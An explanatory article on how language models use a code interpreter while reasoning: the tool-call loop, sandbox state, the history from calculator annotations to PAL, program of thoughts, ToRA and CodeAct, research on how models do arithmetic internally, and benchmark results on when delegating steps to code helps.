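# Code execution in language model reasoning, and how to secure it

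## What happens when a language model runs code

In code execution, a language model writes a short program, usually in Python, while solving a problem. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program, and the output is returned to the model as text. People use code execution for arithmetic, statistics, data files, simulations and searches through many cases, where a computer can give an exact answer with little computation and a language model working in words may not. It also means that code nobody has reviewed runs on a real machine.

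### Why a model needs help with a multiplication

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. This procedure does not include a calculator. To answer 48,271 × 9,364 directly, the model has to write the leading digits first, even though they depend on carries from the digits to their right.

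Models get round this in part by writing out their intermediate reasoning in words before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. For this product, a model might write 48,271 × 9,000 = 434,439,000, 48,271 × 300 = 14,481,300, and 48,271 × 64 = 3,089,344, then add the three. Each step is easier than the whole, and each result stays in the text, where the model can use it to produce later tokens. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 6-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school math problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it was trained to give the final answer without any steps.

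A model can still make mistakes when it writes out its steps. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) shows a chain of thought about a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and takes back 6 unsold ones from a grocery store. The model subtracts the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them, and ends with 62 loaves instead of 74. Its arithmetic is correct, but it misread the problem. In other chains, the plan is sound but the model makes an arithmetic error.

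An interpreter prevents the wrong digit. Python's integers have no fixed size limit, so it always computes 48,271 × 9,364 exactly. A strong model will often get that product right in writing too, but nothing in the way it generates text guarantees it. An interpreter doesn't prevent the bakery mistake, because if the model gives it the same incorrect expression, 200 − 132 − 6, it also returns 62.

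### One pass through the loop

Before the user's question arrives, the application has already put a description into the model's input: a Python tool exists, and a request to use it must take such and such a form. The user then asks for 48,271 × 9,364. The model may write a sentence of reasoning first, and then it writes a tool call, a marked stretch of output that the surrounding software executes instead of showing as an answer. The call names the tool and carries the code:

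```python
product = 48271 * 9364
print(product)
```

The model's turn ends there. The surrounding software recognises the call, extracts the two lines and passes them to a sandbox, an environment that restricts what executed code can read, change, consume and contact. The interpreter inside the sandbox does the multiplication and prints 452009644.

The software collects the result. *Code execution tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the tool it offers with its Claude models, lists the parts of a result: the program's printed output, any error messages, and a return code that is zero if the command succeeded. Here the output is 452009644, there are no error messages, and the return code is 0. If the model had misspelt a function name, the software would have returned an error message in the same way, and the model could have corrected the code and tried again.

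The software then adds the result to the conversation as text and runs the model again on the question, tool call and output. The model predicts its next tokens from this text, which now includes the product, and writes that 48,271 × 9,364 = 452,009,644. This reply contains no tool call, so the loop stops and the user sees the answer.

The language model only decides to request code execution, writes the code, and later reads the result. The rest is conventional software that a programmer can inspect line by line: the parser that finds the call, the sandbox, the interpreter, and the program that assembles the conversation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI made the same point when it announced its first tools in March 2023, explaining that a language model by itself can only emit text, and that another process has to act on any instructions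 in it.

The model receives only the text that the machine returns. If the script above lacked its second line, the interpreter would compute the product correctly, but the model would not receive it. When the result is returned, the model copies nine digits from it and adds the commas, using the same token-by-token prediction that produces the rest of its text.

The loop can also run in different places. With Anthropic's client-executed tools, the developer's application carries out each request and sends the result back. For example, Anthropic publishes the request format for its shell command tool, but the commands run on whatever machine the developer has chosen. With its server-executed tools, which include code execution, Anthropic's servers run the code and may repeat the loop several times, up to a limit, before the developer receives a response. The model does much the same thing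 in both cases, but whose machine is at risk and who has to build the sandbox are different.

### What survives from one call to the next

A multiplication needs one pass. Harder problems can take dozens, and then it matters what the interpreter still has in memory when the next piece of code arrives. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, give a compact notation for this. At turn $t$ the situation consists of the problem $x$, the history of the exchange so far $H_t$, and the state of the sandbox $E_t$. The model takes an action $a_t$, either some reasoning in words or some code. If it is code, the sandbox returns an observation $o_t$, and the next situation is

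$$s_{t+1} = (x,\; H_t \oplus a_t \oplus o_t,\; E_{t+1})$$

where $\oplus$ means appending text. In the example, $a_t$ is the two-line program, $o_t$ is the string 452009644, and $E_{t+1}$ is an interpreter whose memory now holds a variable with the name `product`.

In a stateful session, the interpreter keeps its memory between calls. If one call defines `product`, a later call can consist of just `print(product / 2)`. In a stateless session, every call starts with an empty interpreter, so the same line produces an error, and each program has to repeat its imports, reload its data and redefine whatever it needs.

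Cheng and colleagues use a stateful sandbox, so a model can inspect and extend earlier work without starting again. They gave the same sandbox to two models, which differed in how much they used this earlier work. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote short snippets, averaging 137 tokens, that built on variables and functions from earlier calls. MiniMax-M2.7, from the Chinese developer MiniMax, wrote programs averaging 325 tokens that tended to define everything again. Self-contained programs take more text, but they can be rerun and checked on their own, and a wrong value left over from an abandoned attempt can't affect them.

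Commercial tools fall between these extremes because they treat files and variables differently. Anthropic starts a new container for each request unless the developer passes back the identifier of an earlier one. Reusing a container preserves its files, but it preserves Python variables only with newer versions of the tool and a setting that lets code inside the sandbox call other tools. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation, a container expires after 20 minutes without use, and its files and any Python objects in its memory are permanently lost.

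The conversation is stored separately from the program's variables. An hour later, the model may still be able to read the text 452009644 and the line that defined `product`, even though the variable no longer exists. A model that assumes the transcript shows the machine's current state will write code that fails. Anthropic warns of a related confusion in applications that offer two places to run code, where Claude sometimes acts as if files or variables in one were available in the other.

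Strictly, a container is an isolated group of processes that shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and processes. Product documentation uses the word more loosely. OpenAI describes its containers as virtual machines, which in strict usage have their own kernels. The difference affects how hard it is for code to escape.

### From calculator to chain of thought

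The idea began with a calculator. In October 2021 Cobbe and colleagues, at OpenAI, released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and found that their models often got the arithmetic wrong. So they added calculator annotations to the training solutions, in the form `4*2=<<4*2=8>>8`. During training these were ordinary tokens. At test time, when the model had written a well-formed expression and an equals sign inside the brackets, software computed the value with Python and inserted it in place of the model's own result. If the calculation failed or took too long, the model's result was used. In November 2022 two groups went from single expressions to whole programs. Gao and colleagues had the model write its reasoning steps as Python and left the solving to the interpreter. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) separated computation from reasoning in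 much the same way. These program-aided language models could use a full programming language, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments they no longer received results while writing. The program ran once, at the end, and its output was the answer. Gao and colleagues noted that one could instead run the code piece by piece and feed each result back to the model.

OpenAI brought code execution to consumers with Code Interpreter for ChatGPT, which it announced on March 23, 2023, at first for a small group from a waiting list. It began rolling the tool out in beta to all paying ChatGPT Plus users on July 6. Code Interpreter ran Python in a session that lasted as long as the conversation, so later calls could build on earlier ones, and users could upload files for it to work on. OpenAI next moved tool calls into the model's reasoning with o3 and o4-mini, released on April 16, 2025. These reasoning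 models write a long internal chain of thought before they reply. According to their system card (OpenAI, 2025), the document describing the models and their safety tests, they use tools within that chain of thought, for instance running Python to analyse data. By late 2026, OpenAI's documentation described GPT-6 Astra using Python to crop, zoom and rotate images that it needs to examine.

The 2025 models also differed in their training. OpenAI (2025) said in the release announcement that it had used reinforcement learning to teach both models when to use tools as well as how. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a program scores each one, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score can be simple. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) give 1 if the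 final answer matches the correct one and −1 if it does not. This score doesn't separately reward running code, so the model has to learn over many attempts when running a program helps it reach the correct answer.

### What else the interpreter will run

The interpreter that runs `48271 * 9364` is general-purpose and can do far more than multiplication requires. It will also open files, start other programs, fill a disk, loop forever and connect to other computers unless something outside it blocks these actions. It will do so whether the code comes from the user's request, a mistake by the model, or an instruction that somebody hid in an uploaded file. Many machines also hold credentials (passwords, keys and tokens that grant access to other systems), which a program running there may be able to read.

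In its March 2023 announcement, OpenAI called proper sandboxing the primary consideration in connecting a model to an interpreter. It limited each session's resources and cut the executed code off from the internet, though it acknowledged that the lack of internet access made the tool less useful.

A model that runs code raises two questions. The first is which reasoning mistakes execution removes, which it leaves in place, as in the bakery example, and whether the model can learn to tell when a program is worth writing. The second is what is needed to confine the code, so that a program written to multiply two numbers cannot escape its sandbox, use computing power it wasn't granted, or read a credential.

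## Which steps to hand to the interpreter

A tool call is worth making when the model is likely to get a step wrong by reasoning in text and a program can do that step reliably. Researchers have studied these errors by examining how models calculate internally and by measuring how often they get longer calculations right.

### How a model adds two numbers

A language model is a stack of layers. For every token, each layer updates a long list of numbers that holds what the model has computed so far. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and simple units called neurons respond to patterns at a single position. Interpretability research tries to work out what these parts do. Three studies of general-purpose models found that they can add correctly with a looser method than the columns and carries taught in school.

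In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to study Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta. They gave the model the prompt "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's output with its output on an unrelated prompt, "21 + 17 =". If the correct answer then became much less likely, the component mattered. The components that mattered formed a small circuit. A few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and neurons in the second half of the network build up the answer there. On problems the model could already solve, this circuit accounted for 96% of its performance.

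The circuit needs only about 200 neurons in each of those later layers, or 1.5% of the layer, and the researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when an operand is even or falls within a certain range. Each neuron slightly raises the score of the answers that fit its rule, and these small increases add up to give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics". The prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, so a lack of rules doesn't explain the errors. Together, though, those neurons raised the score of the correct answer slightly less.

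Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar mixture in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it adds 36 and 59. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of internal activity with a recognisable meaning, and mapped how they influence one another. Two paths run in parallel. One estimates the total at around 92, while the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they produce 95, although the model's explanation, when prompted for one, is that it carried the 1. The study examines individual examples closely and gives no accuracy figure. Anthropic also cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

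How could a network find a final digit without carrying? Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that it turns numbers into angles. They analysed three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that they could approximate the internal state for a number $a$ by

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,\Bigl[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Bigr]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

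where $C$ is a matrix that they fitted to the model. The first entry grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair goes round a circle once every $T$ numbers, like the hand of a clock, so the pair for $T = 10$ tracks the last digit and the pair for $T = 2$ tracks odd and even. On the ten-hour clock, each unit is 36 degrees. The number 36 points to 216 degrees and 59 points to 324. Adding them gives 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is where 5 sits.

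Kantamneni and Tegmark examined GPT-J most closely. When they replaced the inputs of its key neurons with values computed from waves of this kind, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. They could not isolate the operation that adds the angles, so that part remains a hypothesis.

The studies differ on whether this counts as an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one coherent procedure, while Nikankin and colleagues treat the periodic patterns as one ingredient among many. The difference matters little for deciding what to delegate, because on either account the model gives the answer with the most support from many approximate signals, and a little noise can change that answer to a nearby one. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% of the 10,000 two-digit sums right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. But the newest of these models dates from 2024, and the two studies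 of open models used numbers short enough to fit in a single token. A model that processes numbers digit by digit may well work differently.

### Longer numbers

Multiplication is harder, because every digit of one number must be multiplied by every digit of the other. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplication problems without letting them write out steps. Google's Gemma-4-E2B got 40% right when both numbers had two digits, 18% for two digits by three, 2.6% for three by three and 0.8% for three by four. The best of the five, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 60.8% right on the whole set, in which nearly half the problems were two digits by two.

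Some of the wrong answers fit the idea that models have separate signals for a number's size and for its repeating patterns. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, it missed by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. The model seems to track whether the digit is odd or even better than it tracks the digit itself. The effect was weaker in the other Qwen models and absent in Gemma and Llama. Still, an answer that looks plausible and is only 1% off is hard for a reader to catch.

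Larger models can handle longer calculations before they fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 59% on three-digit products to 4% on four-digit ones. Newer models do much better. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit products right with written reasoning switched off and ten solved examples in its prompt. Such a model should handle even longer calculations when it writes out the steps.

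*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measures the difficulty of a multiplication by its arithmetic load, which is the total number of digits in the two numbers times the number of those digits that aren't zero. The load of 47 × 36 is 16, and the load of 48,271 × 9,364 is 81. Across models from Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and xAI, accuracy fell steeply as the load rose and was often near zero past 100, which is the load of two five-digit numbers without zeros. The models identified the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, whether the input was text, images or audio, even where they multiplied them wrongly.

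### How small errors add up

Long multiplication of a five-digit number by a four-digit number takes 5 × 4 = 20 one-digit products. If the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the chance that all $n$ steps are right is

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $n = 20$, this gives about an 82% chance of getting all twenty products right. If the additions and carries bring the total to fifty equally reliable steps, the chance drops to roughly 60%. Balter and colleagues write the same relation in terms of an error rate $\varepsilon$, as $(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The number of steps grows with the product of the two digit counts, and accuracy falls exponentially with the number of steps. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100 one-digit products, and the chance of getting them all right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

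Independence means that a slip in one step makes a slip in another neither more nor less likely. This can't be strictly true of a language model, which generates each digit from the digits before it, but dropping the assumption has a limited effect. If each of the twenty products has a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one error is between 1% and 20 × 1% = 20%, whether or not the errors are independent. The chance of a run with no errors is therefore between 80% and 99%, and independence puts it near the bottom of that range. The chance is higher if errors cluster in the same few hard problems, because more of the other runs are then free of errors.

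A bigger weakness of the formula is that it treats all steps as equally reliable. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model with 10.6 million parameters that got the one-digit products right and attached the right number of zeros, yet scored 0% on whole multiplications. It failed on the last line, where it had to sum as many as nine terms at once, although it could add two numbers almost perfectly. Patil and colleagues told seven much larger models, including GPT-4o Mini, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 235B, to work step by step and saw something similar. All seven could sum twelve one-digit products, but their accuracy collapsed somewhere between twenty and thirty.

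Accuracy on chains of dependent steps fell just as abruptly. GPT-4o Mini solved every chain of up to four steps and none of five or more. If $p$ were constant, the score would decline smoothly, and a model that never failed at four steps would rarely fail at five. The sudden drop may be partly because the running total tends to grow along the chain, which makes the later steps harder. Accuracy also fell as the number of carries rose in most of the sizes that Bolton and colleagues tested. However, a reasoning model can do better than $p^n$ predicts by rereading its working, catching a slip and redoing the step.

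If the model passes the whole multiplication to Python, the chain gets shorter because the twenty products and all the additions no longer count toward $n$. The model still has to set up the expression, write the code and copy the result, and errors in those steps limit its accuracy. A model that misreads one word problem in ten will get at most about 90% of them right, unless it notices that the output looks odd and rereads the question.

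### What the theory proves

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) argue that an interpreter not only removes slips but also lets a model reach solutions that it couldn't reach before. They define a model's empirical support as the set of trajectories, or complete attempts, that it produces with at least some small probability $\varepsilon$. Their theorem is that, for some $\varepsilon$ and some family of problems, the text-only model's empirical support is strictly smaller than that of the same model with a tool.

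To show that the tool takes nothing away, Lin and Xu point out that a model can always decline to use it, and can then write anything the text-only model could. To show that the tool adds something, they imagine a random oracle, a black box that returns a random string of $m$ bits for each new input and repeats that string whenever the input comes back. If a problem requires the string, the model with the tool gets it in one call. The text-only model has to guess, so its probability of producing the same successful trajectory $y^*$ is

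$$q_{\text{text}}(y^*) = p_{\text{tool}}(y^*) \cdot 2^{-m}$$

For a 256-bit string, the last factor is about $10^{-77}$. For any threshold $\varepsilon$ between the two probabilities, only one of the two models can reach $y^*$.

The theorem shows only that such problems exist, not whether ordinary problems resemble them. Nobody can work out a random oracle's output by reasoning, but a model could in principle work through, in words, anything Python computes, given enough steps. That includes the cryptographic hash functions that Lin and Xu offer as a practical counterpart to the oracle. The argument that the tool takes nothing away concerns what a model can do once it has a tool, and doesn't guarantee what a real model will do.

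Lin and Xu's argument about token use comes closer to everyday problems. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, and stays that length for a billion. Checking ten million numbers in words, at ten tokens each, takes 100 million tokens, and Lin and Xu capped responses in their experiments at 16,384. A program can solve a system of 1,000 equations with one call to a numerical library, while the tokens needed to write out the full elimination grow with the cube of the number of equations. So for any token budget, there is a problem size at which the written version no longer fits but the program still does.

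This argument counts tokens but not running time, so it would favor handing the interpreter a loop over $2^{100}$ cases, even though the loop would never finish. It also assumes that the data can reach the program without passing through the conversation. A matrix with a million entries takes few tokens only if it is in a file or the code generates it. Finally, the argument compares the same algorithm in words and in code, but a different algorithm may be short enough to do in words. A model that can't add the numbers from 1 to ten million one at a time can still find the sum in one line using $n(n+1)/2$.

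### Testing it on real models

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning to use Python and tested it on competition math problems. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. On the 2025 AIME, an American contest with 30 problems, the model with Python scored 68.4% on single attempts, compared with 51.8% for the text-only model. With 256 attempts, the model with Python scored 96.7% (29 problems) and the text-only model 86.7% (26 problems). On 512 hard problems from Omni-MATH, the model with Python solved 15.4% that the text-only model missed in 256 attempts, and missed 1.8% that the text-only model solved.

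Python helps even on problems with little to compute, which suggests that it does more than improve calculation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each problem suited an algorithmic solution, and on the lowest-rated problems Python still gave an advantage of about nine points at 256 attempts.

The model with Python had gone through reinforcement learning, while the text-only model in these figures was plain Qwen3-8B, so some of the gap may come from the training. Earlier work that Lin and Xu cite found that reinforcement learning on text alone tends to improve single attempts, but that the original model catches up over many. This is evidence that training doesn't explain the whole gap at 256 attempts, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the interpreter.

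Offering a model a tool may lower its accuracy even if the model hardly uses it. Cheng and colleagues offered Python to Qwen3-30B-Thinking without training it further. Its accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of hard contest problems, fell from 66.0% to 58.0%, although it made almost no calls. The offer itself seems to have disturbed the model's reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (Hwang, Lee and Kang, 2026) reports a smaller drop for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, from 65.0% to 62.6% across five contests, which is within the margin of error. So a model that hasn't been trained to use an interpreter may gain nothing from one, even on problems where the theory favours it.

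### Choosing what to delegate

Code is most clearly useful for arithmetic with many digits or many terms. The studies of errors found that models have trouble with long sums as much as with long products, so a model should use code to add a column of thirty small numbers, even though each addition is trivial. A frontier model rarely needs code for a single two-digit product. Python's integers are exact, but its floating-point numbers carry only about sixteen significant digits, so testing whether two of them are equal can give the wrong answer.

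Search suits code because of the token cost. One problem in Lin and Xu's experiments concerns a polygon with $m$ sides of length $a$ and $n$ sides of length $b$, drawn inside a circle of radius $a + b$. It asks for how many pairs $(m, n)$, with both numbers at most 100, such a polygon exists. The model reasoned in words until it had an equation,

$$m \arcsin\frac{x}{2} + n \arcsin\frac{1-x}{2} = \pi$$

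and then had Python test all 10,000 pairs for a solution, which gave 940. Going through the pairs in words would have been hopeless. But no interpreter would have found the equation in the question.

Simulation works in much the same way. A few lines of Python can run ten thousand random trials and estimate a probability with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. The interpreter runs the trials exactly, but the estimate is only as good as the model's description of the process. The case for code is even stronger with data files. A program can read a file directly and return only the average, whereas a model working in words would first need every row in its input.

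The model still interprets the problem and sets it up, as in the bakery problem. Cheng and colleagues note that tools help more when a problem is computationally hard than when it requires a conceptual insight. Code can also hide a bad set-up. In one of their examples, Qwen3-30B-Thinking used a standard formula to count the arrangements of a symmetrical object and got 75.625. A count must be a whole number, so one of the model's assumptions had to be wrong. The model then wrote a program with the same assumptions built in. The program silently rounded the result down, and the model answered 75 instead of the correct 88.

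An interpreter can help with only part of a proof. A program can test a conjecture on thousands of examples, and a single counterexample refutes it, but no number of successful tests proves a claim about infinitely many cases. In another of Lin and Xu's problems, the model used one simple case to work out that the answer was probably $\sqrt{3}$. It then used Python to find the roots of several other polynomials, which helped it decide what to prove, and turned to algebra for an argument that covered every case. Theorem provers can check a formal proof line by line, but the model still has to state the right theorem and find the proof.

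The point at which a model hands a calculation to the interpreter also matters. Hwang and colleagues describe models that do some arithmetic in prose and then copy the result into a program as a constant. Suppose a model works out 48,271 × 64 in words, writes 3,089,244 instead of 3,089,344, and has Python compute 434439000 + 14481300 + 3089244. Python correctly returns 452,009,544, which is 100 less than the true product, and gives no error message because the code is valid. The two-line program that multiplies 48271 by 9364 avoids this mistake because it takes both numbers from the question and leaves every intermediate value to the interpreter.

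## Writing the program and using its result

A developer can use the prompt and surrounding software to give a model an interpreter without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Published methods differ mainly in how much of a program's output the model receives before it answers.

### One program, run once

In program-aided language models (PAL), which Gao and colleagues published in 2022, the model never sees its program's output. Its prompt contains a few problems solved with short Python programs, followed by a new problem, and the model continues the pattern by writing a program for it. In one of their examples, paraphrased here, Mohamed is now twice 30 years old, Kody was half Mohamed's age four years ago, and the problem is to find Kody's age now.

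A chain of thought for this problem says that Mohamed is 30 × 2 = 60, so four years ago Mohamed was 60 − 4 = 56. Kody was then 56 / 2 = 28, and is now 28 + 4 = 32. As a program, the solution looks like this:

```python
mohamed_now = 30 * 2
mohamed_then = mohamed_now - 4
kody_then = mohamed_then / 2
kody_now = kody_then + 4
print(kody_now)
```

The steps are the same, but the model now names each quantity and writes a formula for getting it from the others, instead of writing 60, 56, 28 or 32. The interpreter calculates the values and prints 32.0.

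Gao and colleagues tried this on 13 tasks. Eight were sets of math word problems, three were about dates, tables and rows of coloured objects, and two were small algorithmic exercises, such as counting the vegetables in a shopping list. They used Codex, which OpenAI had trained on code. On GSM8K, the grade-school problems that Cobbe and colleagues released, Codex solved 72.0% with programs and 65.6% with chains of thought. PaLM-540B, a larger model from Google, solved 56.9% with chains of thought.

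The gap between chains of thought and programs widened when the numbers were larger. Gao and colleagues made a harder test, GSM-Hard, by replacing numbers in the GSM8K problems with much larger ones, such as 9,412,763. Codex solved 23.3% of these problems with chains of thought and 61.2% with programs. In 16 of 25 pairs that the researchers compared by hand, Codex's reasoning was the same for the easy and hard versions, so the error was usually in the arithmetic and not the plan. Using large numbers in the worked examples too raised the chain-of-thought score only to 23.8%.

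All but 50 of GSM-Hard's 1,319 reference answers come from programs that PAL generated, rerun with the new numbers, although Gao and colleagues checked 25 of those programs and found them all correct. Some of the questions also no longer make sense, such as one about a rink with 75 bumper cars, of which 9,318,738 are red. Python multiplies large integers as reliably as small ones, so PAL's own drop of eleven points probably comes from the programs that Codex wrote for such questions.

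### Is it the code or the interpreter?

In PAL, the model writes code instead of prose, and an interpreter does the calculation instead of the model. To separate the effects of these two changes, Gao and colleagues had Codex write the program and then give the answer itself, with no interpreter. Its score on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, not far above the 19.7% it got when answering without intermediate steps.

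This result is less decisive than it looks because the test was harsher than necessary. It removed the interpreter and also left Codex nowhere to write intermediate values. A chain of thought leaves 60, 56 and 28 in the text, where the model can use them, but a program contains only names and operations, so Codex had to go straight from the last line to the final number.

In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 40 algorithmic tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, graph problems and hard optimization problems. Each model attempted every problem once by reasoning in words. It also wrote a program and traced it in words to reach an answer, and then Python ran the same program. Accuracy was 17.21% with reasoning in words, 17.37% with the traced program and 48.84% with the executed one. The first two figures are statistically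 indistinguishable. Execution succeeded where tracing failed in 33.08% of cases, and the reverse happened in only 1.61%.

So on these tasks, the benefit came from running the code. The size of the benefit won't carry over to everyday questions, because the tasks all suit a program, and the six models, which include Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, are well behind the best of late 2026. A model can learn to trace programs better, but *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) names operations such as multiplying large numbers and computing logarithms as the main remaining weakness.

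How the model writes the program still affects whether it is right. When Gao and colleagues replaced descriptive variable names like `mohamed_then` with single letters, the score dropped from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the chain-of-thought score. Adding comments that explained each letter brought it back to 69.0%. The wording of names and comments doesn't change what the interpreter computes, so it can only have helped the model. Putting the whole solution into one expression lowered the score to 47.8%.

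Chen and colleagues found almost the same thing with program of thoughts, their version of the idea. Their score of 71.6% on GSM8K fell to 60.2% with meaningless variable names and to 45.8% when the model had to write the final equation directly. A program of this kind is also a chain of thought, so the model must be able to read its own earlier lines. It must also be able to code. An early OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, solved 26.5% of GSM8K in words but only 8.6% with programs.

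### Program of thoughts, and what a calculator misses

Program of thoughts and PAL are similar methods, and their scores on GSM8K differ by less than half a point. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, program of thoughts scored 85.2% and PAL scored 79.4%. But Chen and colleagues chose worked examples for program of thoughts separately for each benchmark, while Gao and colleagues reused examples from earlier work on chains of thought for PAL, so the difference may have little to do with the method.

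Chen and colleagues made more use of libraries, in particular SymPy, which does algebra with symbols. For a question about an unknown interest rate, the model declares the rate as a symbol, builds up the equation over several lines and has SymPy solve it. They also tested leaving the chain of thought in words and correcting its sums with a calculator. This raised Codex from 63.1% to 65.4% on GSM8K, against 71.6% for whole programs. They attribute the smaller gain to the rigid way the calculator is applied, which misses many of the sums that need correcting. Writing whole programs also raised GPT-4 from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K and from 58.2% to 74.0% on FinQA, a set of questions about company finances where the numbers run into the millions.

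The one-program arrangement is cheap, with one piece of writing by the model and one run. Its weakness is that the model gets no chance to react. A misspelt function name means no answer. A program can also run perfectly and answer a different question:

```python
mohamed_now = 30 * 2
kody_now = mohamed_now / 2
print(kody_now)
```

This prints 30.0 with no error message and a return code of zero. The division is correct, but the program halves Mohamed's current age, while the problem says that Kody was half Mohamed's age four years ago.

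Mistakes of this sort made up nearly all the failures that Chen and colleagues examined on TAT-QA, a set of questions about tables and text from financial reports. Of 198 answers marked wrong, 47% came from programs that assigned the wrong values to variables, 33% from programs with the wrong logic, and 15% from programs with both faults. The remaining 5% were correct.

Sometimes a program's output is correct but doesn't yet answer the question. In one of Chen and colleagues' problems, a program calculates that two trains will meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m., but the multiple-choice options are clock times. They return the number to the model, which can then reason in words that 0.05 hours is three minutes and choose 1:03 p.m.

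### Alternating thought and code

Once the software returns one result, it can return several. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *ToRA*, set out the format that much later work follows. The model writes some reasoning $r_1$ and then a program $a_1$. When it writes the marker that opens an output block, the software pauses it, runs the program and inserts the real output $o_1$. The model continues from there, so a complete trajectory is

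$$\tau = r_1 a_1 o_1 \, r_2 a_2 o_2 \dots r_n$$

where $r_n$ contains the final answer. Gou and colleagues allowed at most three programs per problem.

Gou and colleagues tested the format on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, by showing GPT-4 a few examples of it. GPT-4 scored about 61.6%, which is 19.1 points higher than with words alone and 9.8 points higher than with a single program. The models that the group later trained in this format used an average of 1.02 rounds of code per problem. These models rarely wrote a second program, but they still did better than models trained to write only programs. At least for those models, the reasoning before and after the program probably helped more than the chance to repair it.

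*Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes repair look more important. The researchers restricted how often GPT-4 Code Interpreter, the version of GPT-4 behind OpenAI's 2023 tool, could run code on MATH. Allowing one block of code instead of none raised accuracy by 6.9 points. With no restriction, the model ran code several times per problem and accuracy rose further, to 69.69%, with the largest gain on the hardest problems. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model benefited from reacting to error messages and implausible results, and from writing short programs between steps of reasoning, which may be easier to get right than one long program. Their experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

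The same loop works for tasks other than math. A model that has to look up prices or search a website usually requests each tool call in JSON, a structured text format, and waits for the reply. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, a method in which the model writes Python instead, with each tool available as a function. Checking the prices of twenty products takes twenty separate actions in JSON, but in Python the model can write a loop that checks them all, keeps the results in a variable and prints only the cheapest. At each turn the model sees what the code printed, or the error message if the code failed.

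Wang and colleagues compared the formats on 82 tasks that needed several tools, with a limit of ten turns. The best model, a preview version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with plain-text actions and 52.4% with JSON. It took 5.5 turns on average with Python and 7.7 with plain text. Python gave the highest or joint-highest success rate for 12 of 17 models, but the open models of the time solved at most 16% of the tasks in any format. Like PAL, writing actions in Python depends on a model that can program.

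Even models that program well can do worse with the code loop if they aren't shown how to use it. Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks*, gave CodeAct to four models with no special training in long reasoning. Each model had ten steps, 16,000 tokens of output and four minutes of computing per problem, and the software reported after every turn how much was left. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored 94.7% when reasoning in words but only 37.9% with the code loop. Its score for correcting typos fell from 75.1% to 48.4%.

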